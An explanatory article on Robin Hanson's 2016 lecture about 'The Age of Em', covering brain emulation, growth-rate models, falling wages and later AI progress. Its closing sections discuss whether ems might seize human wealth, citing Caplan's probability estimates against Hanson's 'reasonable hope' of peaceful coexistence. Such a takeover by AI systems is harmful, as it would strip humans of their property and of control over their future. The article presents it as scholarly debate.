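# Robin Hanson's 2016 Talks at Google lecture on "The Age of Em"

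## What was the lecture, and what was Hanson trying to show?

In 2016 the economist Robin Hanson gave a lecture at Google about his book *The Age of Em*, which describes a future economy where nearly all workers are computer models of particular human brains. Hanson thought such models could arrive within about a century. He used standard economics and other social science to estimate what these workers would earn, how they would live and how fast their economy would grow. He also wanted to show that social scientists can say a good deal about the effects of a technology before anyone builds it.

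The lecture is part of Talks at Google, a series in which the company hosts authors and other guests and posts the recordings online. The recording is titled "Work, Love & Life when AI Takes Over | Robin Hanson | Talks at Google". 80,000 Hours' *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018), the page for a podcast interview with Hanson, lists it among further resources as his Google talk on the book.

The exact date of the lecture is uncertain. Hanson appears to have spoken twice in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters, between a talk in Ohio announced for 26 April 2016 (Bowling Green State University, *When Robots Rule the Earth*) and a reading in Oakland advertised for 3 August (Meetup, 2016). One of the two Mountain View talks was probably the Google lecture.

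Hanson gave much the same lecture to many audiences. In *Me in London, Oxford, Istanbul*, he announced six talks in nine days, all but one of them on the book. He was still giving the lecture in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico (Hanson, *The Age of EM*, 2026). The wording and figures below come from another delivery, *The Age of Em*, which the Mormon Transhumanist Association has published with a transcript. In that 54-minute talk, he says he has given over a hundred talks on the subject. The Google version may differ in its examples, numbers and audience questions.

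According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, Hanson took master's degrees in physics and philosophy at the University of Chicago, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, where he worked on AI, and then earned a doctorate in social science at Caltech. He teaches economics at George Mason, writes the blog Overcoming Bias, and did early work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He has also argued for years with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Yudkowsky thinks a "foom" is likely, meaning a very fast, local takeoff in which one AI system improves itself far beyond everything else.

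Oxford University Press published Hanson's book *The Age of Em* in hardback on 1 June 2016. A revised paperback followed on 5 June 2018, with four new sections, 18% more text and 42% more citations.

### Whole brain emulation

Suppose you like a program on an old computer and want it on a new one. You could study the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same job. Or you could write an emulator, which makes the new machine look like the old one to the software, so the old program runs without your needing to understand it.

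Hanson proposed taking the second route with the human brain. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to respond to inputs as that brain would. Hanson calls a working emulation an "em" when he considers it as a person and a worker. He counts ems as a form of artificial intelligence, which helps explain the "AI" in the recording's title. They have little in common with chatbots, because an em's mind is copied from a scanned person, with that person's habits, skills and memories, rather than written or trained from scratch.

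Making an em requires three technologies, and Hanson said none was good enough yet. Computers must be cheap, fast and highly parallel. Scanners must capture a particular brain in enough spatial and chemical detail to show which type of cell sits where and what it connects to. Neuroscientists must also model how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. The computer then runs these cell models, connected as they are in the scan. If the scan and the models are good enough, the emulation has the same input-output behavior as the original brain. With eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, it could talk with people and work. It would remember being the human up to the moment of the scan, so someone would have to convince it that it was the emulation. The first scans would probably destroy the brain, so Hanson inferred that the first ems would have to come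 from volunteers.

The software analogy makes this sound easier than it is. An engineer who writes an emulator usually has the old chip's specification and knows which operations the new machine must reproduce, but there is no specification for a brain. Researchers would have to find out which features of a cell affect its signals and which they can ignore, and that requires understanding cells, though not minds. Hanson partly allowed for this, saying that the wait depends on how much detail of the brain's structure the models must include, since more detail means more years of modeling and more computing per brain. He expected an answer in roughly a century even in the worst case, but he didn't derive that figure in the talk.

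The transition also depends on which technology is ready last, and in the book Hanson considers each possibility. If cheap computers come last, people see the change coming and the transition is broad. If scanning comes last, they still see it coming but the transition is narrow. If cell models come last, the transition is narrow and takes people by surprise. This is presumably because the price of computing falls predictably, while a single laboratory could produce the last missing cell model when hardware for huge numbers of ems is already cheap. The book recommends speeding up cell modeling, which would make it less likely that cell models come last.

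A clan is all the ems descended from the same original human. An economy's doubling time is how long its output takes to double at a steady growth rate, which is about ten years at 7% a year. A growth era is a long period of roughly steady exponential growth, such as foraging, farming or industry, and Hanson expected ems to begin a new one with a doubling time of about a month. A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker in existence, which meant mostly food, clothes, heat and shelter for a subsistence farmer and means hardware, energy and cooling for an em. Hanson expected most ems to earn little more than a subsistence wage because copying would make workers so plentiful.

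### Method and assumptions

Hanson divided thinking about the future into three kinds. Some people project current trends, such as falling fertility. Some imagine a disruptive technology, such as self-driving cars, and estimate when it will arrive and what it will cost. Others, including Hanson, take the technology as given and ask how the rest of the world would change. He thought this third kind was rare because the people who understand new technology tend to believe that social scientists make things up. He had heard this claim himself as a physics student.

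Hanson went through the academic fields one at a time, applied each field's standard results to a world with cheap ems, wrote down the predictions, and moved on when the analysis got hard. Oxford Martin School's *The age of Em* (2016), the abstract for a delivery of the talk that October, also describes a baseline scenario drawn from academic consensus in many disciplines. Hanson claimed no originality beyond asking an unusual question. He compared himself to the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there, and said that theorists everywhere do the same.

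That is a fair defense, but the gaps in the picture follow a pattern. The forecast is most detailed where standard theory is strong, as with wages or the size of cities, and has little detail where outcomes depend on something theory handles badly, such as a war or a political movement in the first months.

Hanson made several simplifying assumptions to get definite answers. He relied mainly on supply and demand analysis, which assumes that every market has many buyers and sellers and little regulation. In such a world no one is in charge, and things can happen that nobody likes. The assumption of weak regulation is open to doubt, since governments regulate labor heavily now and would have strong reasons to take an interest in workers who can copy themselves. When an audience member asked how to stop the em era, Hanson said it would probably take a strong world government able to check what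 every computer was running. He thought this possible but dangerous, and doubted that governments would have the capacity in time.

He also skipped the transition. People in the middle of an upheaval are anxious and unsure where things are going, so their behavior is harder to predict than it is once they are used to their world. The scenario therefore describes the em era after it has settled, and stops before whatever comes next. That period lasts only a year or two by the calendar, but ems would have time to settle because Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human and would experience those years as a millennium or more. The omission matters most to ordinary humans, who would lose their wages during the transition.

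Hanson also assumes that an em's owner or employer can turn it on or off, copy it, erase it, and run it fast or slow, but cannot edit it. Nobody can take one em's music and combine it with another's memory of a Christmas vacation, because nobody understands the insides well enough. (In the book, Hanson allows a limited set of useful "tweaks".) Ems that no one can redesign stay psychologically human, so the evidence that economists and psychologists have gathered about humans still applies to them. They need rest, grow less flexible with experience, and care about friends and status. If engineers learned to edit ems freely, the workers could drift out of the human range, and much of Hanson's evidence would no longer apply to them.

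### What Hanson set aside

Discussions of this technology, which science fiction often calls uploading, usually focus on philosophical questions, such as whether an emulation is even possible, whether it would be conscious, and whether an emulation of you would be you. Hanson called these questions fascinating but said he would ignore them, because people had neglected the question of what would actually happen.

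Most of the forecast doesn't depend on whether ems are conscious. An employer who needs a contract drafted would pay the same wage whether or not the em has an inner life. On identity, Hanson needed only to predict ems' attitudes. Suppose an em makes a copy of itself to stand in line at a government office, and the copy ends when the errand is done. Hanson predicted that ems would see the ending as something they won't remember and not as a death, because a competitive world selects for ems who can live with the arrangement. He compared it to taking a drug at a party that wipes out all memory of the evening, and he said explicitly that he was not making a claim about the correct philosophy.

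The question of whether ems are conscious is harder to set aside when the lecture turns to whether this future would be good. One of the attractions Hanson listed was a vast population of ems who find their lives worth living, but that is an attraction only if ems have experiences.

Hanson said repeatedly that he was not recommending the scenario. It was his best guess at what would happen "if we did the least to avoid it", and he said listeners who disliked it should change it. He would have been happy for it to sound like a business case book. He worried that audiences judge too soon, and suggested that someone from a thousand years ago would love or hate the present depending on the first few things they heard about it. He is less neutral in the book, where he judges that the em world does well by several standards, including the utilitarian one of how many creatures find their lives worth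 living. He also gives advice there on policy and on how to survive the change, which is to own assets and not rely on wages.

### The odds

Hanson did not expect the whole picture to come true. He estimated the chance at 1 in 1,000, according to *The Age of Em*, Singularity Weblog's page for an October 2016 interview.

Odds like that are almost inevitable for such a detailed forecast. If a forecast makes 31 independent claims, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.8^31, or about one in a thousand. Yet on average about 25 of the claims would be right, and a reader who had absorbed those would know a lot about the future.

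Hanson's claims, however, are not independent. Nearly all of them need cheap ems to arrive while human-like labor is still in demand, before other kinds of AI can do most of the work. If that doesn't happen, most of his conclusions fail. His forecast therefore depends on both his premises and what he infers from them, and his method is much better suited to the inferences. For each open parameter, he picked the value that seemed most likely, or one simple enough to support further analysis, and fitted the results into a single consistent scenario. He then briefly considered variations such as shallower emulation, faster progress in other AI software, laws against copying, and a much larger number of clans. This detail lets a reader who rejects one premise trace which conclusions change. It also lets people prepare for specific problems, such as workers who own nothing but their ability to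 work, which they couldn't do if told only that brain emulation would change everything.

Hanson also made a more general argument about where scholars should spend their effort. Wescott (2016), in a profile for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, reports Hanson's view that academics throw away useful thinking when they insist on ideas with strong supporting evidence. Hanson's rough count on Amazon found that about 20% of books had the keyword "history" and 1% had the keyword "future". If there is so little serious work on the future, a book about an unlikely scenario may still be worth writing.

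That is a reason to write the scenario down, but not to believe it. Added detail tends to make a story seem more plausible but less likely to be true. The interviewer in Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* called Hanson's vision of a future society the most "kaleidoscopically coherent" they had encountered, and his method does produce coherence. Hanson needed a different kind of evidence for the premise that a new era is coming and that brain emulations will start it, and he looked for it in the long history of economic growth.

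## Why did Hanson expect a sudden jump in growth, and why from brain emulations?

Hanson expected growth to jump because it seems to have jumped twice before. He divided human history into three growth eras. The foragers' economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farmers' roughly every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy has doubled roughly every 15 years. Each change between eras took less time than the old economy took to double once.

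Farming grew 250 times as fast as foraging (250,000 ÷ 1,000), and industry about 67 times as fast as farming (1,000 ÷ 15). If the next speed-up were about as large as one of these, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to about 22 days (250-fold) or 82 days (67-fold). Hanson used a round figure of one month, which would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year. He expected the change to come sometime in the next century or so and to take ten years or less.

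Someone in 1700 who knew only about the jump from foraging to farming could have used the same rule. Dividing 1,000 years by 250 gives a doubling time of four years, and the true figure was 15. That forecast would have been almost four times too fast, but much closer than a forecast of no change.

### The growth-modes paper

Hanson had been working on this idea since 1998, when he suggested in a short online message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, that the economy might move within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. He made the full argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). According to Open Philanthropy, he was the first to study economic output, not just population, over such a long period.

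Hanson started from the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world output. De Long based these mostly on population figures, since consumption per person barely changed for most of history. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates, of about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

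He then fitted two models. One simply adds up four exponential curves. The other combines three curves, for hunting, farming and industry, with a formula that lets each change be sudden or gradual:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old way of growing, y is the output of the new one, and a is fitted to the data. If a is 1, the two outputs add. If a is very large, the economy switches at once to whichever is bigger, and as a approaches 0, the change slows without limit. Hanson's fit gave an a of 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry, so the first was sharp and the second gradual. He thought this made sense because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labor, while farming and industry helped each other.

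| | Four curves added | Three curves combined |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling times | 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years | 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Growth from 1900 to 2000, predicted from earlier data (actual: 37-fold) | 35-fold | 22-fold |
| Next doubling time | 18 days to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Possible start of the next era | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | 1976, 1996 or 2072 |

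Both models fit much better than a hyperbola, a single curve that keeps accelerating. The hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinite output in 2004. But each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers, compared with two or three for a simple hyperbola, so we should expect them to fit better.

Hanson preferred the three-curve model, which did worse at predicting the twentieth century and has not done well since. In the model, industry overtakes the older economy in 2020, and the formula then implies growth of about 5.7% a year. World output has grown by about 3 to 4% a year this century, a rate that doubles it in about twenty years.

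The forecast of a one-month doubling time depends on counting the industrial revolution as a single jump. But the four-curve model includes a stage between farming and industry with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson suspected that this stage was only there to smooth out the industrial revolution. If it was real, the last two speed-ups were about 15-fold and 4-fold, and repeating one of them would make the next doubling time one year or four years.

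The ancient data are also thin. The 250-fold speed-up depends on the forager growth rate, which rests largely on the two population estimates before 10,000 BC. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that Hanson has complained about population estimates for this period, though it found that its own conclusions did not depend much on them. Hanson tried to find a third jump by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier era, with brain size doubling every 34 million years. That gives a speed-up of about 150-fold, but he admitted that brain size is not obviously comparable to economic output.

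There may not have been separate eras of growth. According to *A note on historical economic growth*, the much faster growth since the industrial revolution could reflect a new way of growing or just continuous acceleration. Hanson's explanation for separate eras was that some ways of growing become possible only once an economy is large, dense or advanced enough. He also thought a new way of growing should exist on a small scale before it takes over. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. If the economy doubles monthly in the next era, such an early sign would give little warning, since a sector growing at that rate would go from one-millionth the size of the economy to matching it in about 20 months.

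Hanson wrote in the May 2000 version that it "seems hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era with a doubling time of days. The weaker wording is closer to what two jumps and a handful of ancient population estimates can support. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* similarly argues, without relying on any one model, that growth has sped up a great deal over history and nobody fully understands why, so it would be a mistake to rule out another speed-up.

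### Three routes to human-level machines

Past growth rates can't show what would cause the next jump. In the growth-modes paper, Hanson mentioned computers that replace most human labor and, more briefly, nanotechnology. In the lecture he focused on machines that can do human work and compared three ways of getting them.

One was to keep improving ordinary software bit by bit. To estimate how long this would take, Hanson asked researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far their area had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human ability. He said they typically answered 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years, and at 5% it takes 400. His figure of two to four centuries comes from this calculation, although the first 20 of those years had already passed.

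The survey was very informal. It began at a 2012 conference on probability in AI, where Hanson made his own guess and a few colleagues roughly agreed (*AI Progress Estimate*). He then added answers from people he met at talks and workshops. Melanie Mitchell put analogical reasoning at 5%, Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%, and Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training below 1%. Boi Faltings said constraint satisfaction had passed human level twenty years earlier.

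The experts gave more mixed answers about whether progress was speeding up than Hanson's lecture suggests. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counted about 15 experts, of whom four said progress was speeding up, three said it was steady and two said it was slowing. The rest gave no answer or may not have been asked.

AI Impacts also compared Hanson's answers with those from a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Extrapolated in the same way, Hanson's survey implied a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI, and the larger one implied 36. Experience explains part of the gap. In the larger survey, answers from the eight people with at least 20 years in their subfield implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24. The more experienced researchers may have had a better sense of how hard the problems are. But if most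 of the progress was recent, averaging over 20 years would understate the field's recent pace, and 67% of the larger group reported that progress had sped up.

Hanson doubted another possibility, that someone would discover a grand theory of intelligence that made everything much easier. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that innovation mostly consists of many small steps, with a few bigger ones, and that citation counts show no field advancing in big leaps. He was also wary of exciting demonstrations, because some had led him to leave graduate school in 1983 to work in AI research.

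That left emulation, which needs no theory of intelligence because it copies a brain that already works. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson explained that the important claim was that ems would come before human-level AI built by the usual methods, even if both took much longer than his estimate of roughly a century.

Some critics replied that ordinary AI would follow so soon after ems that the em era would hardly matter. Hanson answered with a calculation. If human-level AI is three centuries away at current rates, or about 20 doublings of the economy, and ems arrive halfway there, ten doublings remain. If the em economy doubled every month, these would take ten months, but fast-running ems would experience that time as at least ten centuries. The calculation assumes that AI progress keeps its current pace relative to the rest of the economy. It also takes the slow survey estimate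 as given, so it isn't evidence for that estimate.

### Progress since the lecture

Hanson's estimate implies that AI should have covered only another 2.5 to 5% of the distance to human ability in the decade since 2016. That is hard to believe now. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, have improved at many kinds of work at once, including several that Hanson's survey treated as separate fields. Developers built them without a grand theory of intelligence, but the models improved faster than he had projected for ordinary software.

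Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems completing very large software engineering tasks when the results are easy to check. AI is weaker at more open-ended work. For example, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that AI still struggles to run a business. So human-level AI in Hanson's sense has not arrived, but AI already does a lot of useful work.

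Brain emulation is at a much earlier stage. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of that mouse sample.

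Emulating a brain also requires a model of how its cells behave, in addition to a map of their wiring. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simple working model from the fly's wiring and used it to predict which neurons control feeding and grooming. This is encouraging, but we still don't know how much detail a model would need to reproduce a person's memories and skills. Nobody has emulated the brain of a mouse or a human.

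Hanson's estimate of about a century for emulation could still be right, since most of that time remains. But his prediction that emulation would arrive before ordinary AI now looks less likely. He based it on the slow progress of ordinary AI, which now seems much closer. Emulation could still catch up if AI stalled on open-ended work, but the stall would have to be long.

Even if brain science goes well, other forms of AI may still arrive before emulations. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* argues that researchers trying to copy a brain would probably learn enough to build brain-like AI before they had an exact copy. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson responded to this kind of argument by saying that it is very hard to learn from someone else's tangled code. He doubted that looking inside ems would even double the speed of AI progress. But his response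 is about finished ems and doesn't address what researchers would learn while trying to make one.

### Hanson's later views

Hanson has kept his long timelines. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written after the early language model GPT-3 appeared, he gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and said he was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. He thought emulation "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. His earlier estimates gave emulation a larger lead, at one century compared with two to four for other AI.

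His main evidence by then was that far more income went to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI, whose share had long been tiny and was rising very slowly. Income is a sensible measure because it reflects what people will pay for rather than what looks impressive in a demonstration. That measure has begun to change, since AI revenue has grown very rapidly, according to 80,000 Hours.

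Hanson has also argued that ems could matter even if they don't come first. In the book, he gave his analysis at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future. He raised this to 80% in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, arguing that mental work is so varied that no single kind of software is likely to take all of it, so ems could find jobs whenever they arrived. He thought the book would be relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income at first. This argument depends on AI continuing to leave some work to minds like ours. A general-purpose AI that was better and cheaper at nearly everything would leave ems little to do, but Hanson considered the sudden invention of such a system very unlikely.

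As of 2024, Hanson still expected ems to arrive before other cheap human-level AI, and in 2026 he was still lecturing on the book under its original title. But in *AI is Acceleration* he discusses AIs and ems together, as populations that could grow very fast. The growth forecast depends less on which kind of worker arrives first than on whether factories can make that worker as quickly as they make other machines.

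## How would copying workers produce fast growth and low wages?

An economy needs both workers and machines, but factories can make only the machines. Hanson's growth forecast depends on removing that limit. If factories could also make something that does a worker's job, the economy could add both as fast as factories could produce them.

A standard formula shows how much this matters:

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

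Here K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labor, and A is the level of technology. If capital doubles and the number of workers stays the same, output rises only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Doubling output with the same number of workers would take eight times the capital. If capital and labor both double, output doubles too, and doubling both again doubles output again.

In the published version of the talk, Hanson said the economy has had to grow mainly through better machines because the human population doesn't double every 15 years. On The Jim Rutt Show, he called slow population growth a big limit on economic growth today.

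With ems, growth would depend mainly on how fast factories can copy themselves and make the hardware ems run on. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson's estimate that today's factories take one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, quality and variety to their own. Hanson also described 3D printers that can print half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He settled on a doubling time of one month, which also fits his projection from past growth eras.

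The speed of ems contributes little to the fast growth and low wages. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so one em at 1,000 times human speed needs about as much hardware as 1,000 ems at human speed, and does about as much work.

### Hanson's growth model

Hanson worked out a formal version in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* while he was at Berkeley. He took a standard growth model and split labor into human workers and machines that can replace them. He also separated ordinary computers from other capital, because computer prices were falling much faster.

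At first, a machine that could replace a worker would cost more than it would earn, so nobody builds one. Computers make human workers more productive, and wages rise. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until the machines earn the same return as other computers. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

Hanson chose what he considered conservative numbers. The exponents were 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. The human population grew 1.5% a year, general technology improved 1% a year, and computer prices halved every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. The growth rates are then:

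before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = about 4.3%

after: (1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = about 45%

Growth jumps because labor's 0.25 now goes with computers, which get cheaper quickly, instead of with people, who multiply slowly.

| Version of the model | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years |
| Machine workers | 18 months |
| Machine workers, but some jobs only humans can do | 27 months |
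| Machine workers, with all exponents 20% higher | Under 6 months |

In the talk, Hanson said that standard theory makes monthly doubling plausible, but none of these versions of the model gives growth that fast. The model supports only a large increase in growth, and the size of that increase depends on how fast computer prices fall. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, the same formula would give growth of about 25% a year.

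Hanson tried another version of the model in which technology improves with experience. In that version, shifting less than a twentieth of labor's role to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and shifting slightly more left no steady growth rate. He set this version aside to stay conservative, but it would also be of little use for forecasting because such a small change affects its results so much.

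### Falling wages and rising wealth

Suppose a programmer earns $50 an hour and an em who can do the same job costs $1 an hour to run. Whoever makes another copy can gain $49 an hour, so people keep making copies until the wage is close to $1. This would happen even if ems didn't want descendants. A new em could borrow the cost of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages, or an investor could own the em and collect its wages.

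Hanson's argument assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organized to limit competition, according to Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. In the book, Hanson estimated that nearly all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people had been scanned and 1,000 useful mental tweaks were available. Skilled workers would lose most of their extra pay because they would be as easy to copy as anyone else. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

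Total wealth can grow rapidly while wages fall. In Hanson's basic model, three years of growth with machine workers would raise output almost fourfold. The number of machine workers would grow about elevenfold, so pay per worker would fall by about two-thirds. Income from capital would also rise almost fourfold, and if humans kept their share of it, each would be much richer.

Humans would start out owning all the capital. If the economy doubled every month, $10,000 in assets that kept pace with it would be worth about $41 million after a year. But a person with no assets would gain nothing from this growth and could no longer earn a living, except perhaps by serving other humans. Hanson said such people would starve unless they had insurance or some sharing arrangement. He expected some places to provide this and others not to, as in the past.

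Hanson told Paula Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the change might take only five years once it began, so people should prepare in advance. On a page of the book reproduced in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, he notes that taxing retired humans to support other retired humans, unlike today's welfare programs, wouldn't discourage anyone from working. He also expected the human share of total wealth to shrink, because humans would invest less skillfully than ems and spend more of their returns.

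### How ems would live

One of Hanson's examples is an em plumber who remembers working two hours a day for the last 20 years. Each day, when he is rested and ready, 1,000 copies of him are made and each does a two-hour job. One copy continues to the next day and the other 999 end or retire. Together the copies work 2,000 hours. If the one who continues sleeps for eight hours, he has 14 waking hours of leisure, so about 99.3% of the copies' total waking hours are spent working.

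This saves money because only one plumber needs hardware for rest and leisure. Hanson calls the short-lived copies "spurs" and estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, though nobody remembers what the spurs learned on the job. When an audience member asked how ems could have both long hours and leisure, Hanson said the plumber was misremembering, in the sense that his memories are accurate but are a very unrepresentative sample of the hours his copies lived.

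An em running 1,000 times as fast as a human experiences one month as 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Even if the economy doubles every month, that em sees the world change much more slowly than we see ours change.

Hanson thought ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed because of two constraints. Faster ems would have to be closer together to talk without noticeable delays, and at 1,000 times human speed the limit is already about 15 kilometers. Slower ems would find that their jobs had changed before they could make much use of their training, because an em at human speed would see the economy double 12 times in a year.

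Most ems would be copies of a few hundred very productive people, so each person's clan of copies could have millions or billions of members. Hanson expected clan members to trust one another more than family members do, and to use the clan for finance, law and politics. Ems would form classes by speed, with the fastest at the top. An em who couldn't afford to retire at full speed could retire at 1% of that speed for about 1% of the cost.

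Hanson expected ems to return to the values of farmers, with more religion, hierarchy and emphasis on work. He argued that farming societies used religion and pressure to conform to make people accept lives that foragers would have found alien. He thought industrial wealth had weakened those pressures and poverty would bring them back. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, objected on Econlib that richer people are more socially liberal but more economically conservative. Hanson replied that he had explained the kind of conservatism he meant and had cited studies linking national wealth to culture.

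### Could the economy double every month?

Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He thought zoning, other regulation, scarce resources and limited locations would slow growth, as would any essential task that still needed humans. He would have been amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have raised the same objection before farming or industry. Such obstacles may have delayed those eras, but people overcame them. He also thought a city or nation would have a strong reason to remove them if doing so could let it dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks. Even if ems arrived, he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that they would cause monthly doubling.

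Hanson's reply works well against the claim that growth couldn't even double. It is less convincing for a doubling time of one month, because a factory that copies its own machines still needs metal, chips and electricity from elsewhere, and the economy can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing essential input.

Hanson was willing to project the em era through about 20 doublings of output, because earlier eras had lasted a similar number. That would multiply output by about a million. Energy could limit this growth. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew in step with output, it would exceed all that sunlight after about 13 doublings. Hanson expected em hardware to use much less energy than a human brain at the same speed, but efficiency would have to keep improving very quickly.

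In a later Econlib post, Caplan went further and said the economy would never double in as little as a year. Even Yudkowsky took Hanson's side in the comments and asked which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year. Caplan had not identified one. Wages could fall to subsistence even if the economy took years to double, as long as ems multiplied faster than demand for their work.

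### Would ems be docile slaves?

Caplan also thought Hanson had misjudged what ems would be like. He expected employers to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. He expected a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves, because most people, and therefore the law, wouldn't regard them as human. Their owners could then threaten them with pain, because slaves, unlike free workers, can't quit. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly.

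Hanson answered that the most productive people today are not robot-like, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. An audience member at the published talk asked what would happen if ems were legally property. Hanson said slaves are most valuable when wages are high, so an owner would gain little from a worker whose wage barely covered its upkeep. He added that the first ems would be volunteers, who would agree only if they expected not to be enslaved.

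These two arguments are weaker than they look. If wages can reach four times the cost of hardware, an owner who paid only for an em's upkeep could keep up to three-quarters of its earnings. And a volunteer's expectations don't protect later copies from whoever controls the file. Hanson recognized part of this danger in the book, where most ems fear that someone will steal their minds and enslave them.

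In his Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviewed the research on slavery and still found no reason to expect all ems to be slaves. Bradley Hansen objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that some of the review's historical statements were wrong and others debatable.

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages to find out how much of the book depended on this dispute. Caplan judged them 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted Caplan's judgments again and got 63% wrong, or 31% excluding the disagreements about robot-like ems. Both scored a small sample by hand, so the percentages mean little, but the exercise showed that em psychology was their main disagreement.

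The growth and wage forecasts largely hold even if ems are enslaved. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson listed both among the results that don't depend on how docile ems are. But slavery would change who receives the income, since in Caplan's version humans own all the ems and all the wealth.

### Would these lives be good?

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, liked the book and accepted most of its economics. He worried that competition would remove whatever makes ems' lives valuable. Employers could suppress sexual desire, give ems the equivalent of permanent stimulants, or control the reward centers of their brains. Ems might then be able to think only about their task. He doubted that such a world would differ in any interesting way from an economy run entirely by machines.

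Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that these changes would make workers less productive, because breaks improve performance, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and relationships help people work together. He also pointed out that many of the people we admire most are workaholics, including Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding job.

This is a good defense of hard-working lives, but it makes their value depend on what employers find useful. If an em without friendships or idle thoughts were more productive, competition would favor it. Hanson assumes that nobody can edit ems much, which limits this risk, and he said he was offering no long-term assurances.

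### Could regulation keep wages up?

One questioner suggested that abundant solar power might make everyone rich. Hanson replied that a small population of ems could all be rich, but that copying is so easy that the population would grow until wages fell. Another questioner asked about a basic income, and Hanson said it would quickly run out of money if every new copy could claim it. Strong enough population control would keep wages high, and ems wouldn't then need a basic income.

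Control over copying would have to be worldwide. If a city with 1% of world output allowed unlimited copying and doubled its economy every month, its output would match the rest of the world's in about seven months. Hanson told John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that global coordination is very hard, so competition will continue for a long time. Caplan's bottlenecks would make regulation more practical, because slower growth would give governments more time.

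### Why might ems leave humans in peace?

Hanson compared humans in the em era to retirees today. We don't kill retirees and take their property, partly because we care about some of them and partly because doing so would threaten institutions we also rely on. Ems might spare humans for similar reasons. In the question period, he added that ems would be more likely to feel grateful if humans helped create them than if whole regions tried to stop them.

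Caplan replied that many generations of ems would pass in each human year. He calculated that if each generation had, for illustration, a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance of it happening within a year would be about 40%. A 40% chance would require roughly 100 generations a year. An em running 1,000 times as fast as a human would experience 1,000 years in that time, or 40 generations of 25 years each. That lowers the chance to about 18%, which is still alarming.

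Hanson answered that he had called peaceful retirement "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry. Caplan himself thought humans would be safe if ems were as docile as he expected.

Hanson told the audience to worry less about the em era than about what would follow it, which he didn't try to predict. He said ems might keep improving ordinary software until it could do their jobs more cheaply. Ems would then lose their wages, as humans had a year or two earlier.

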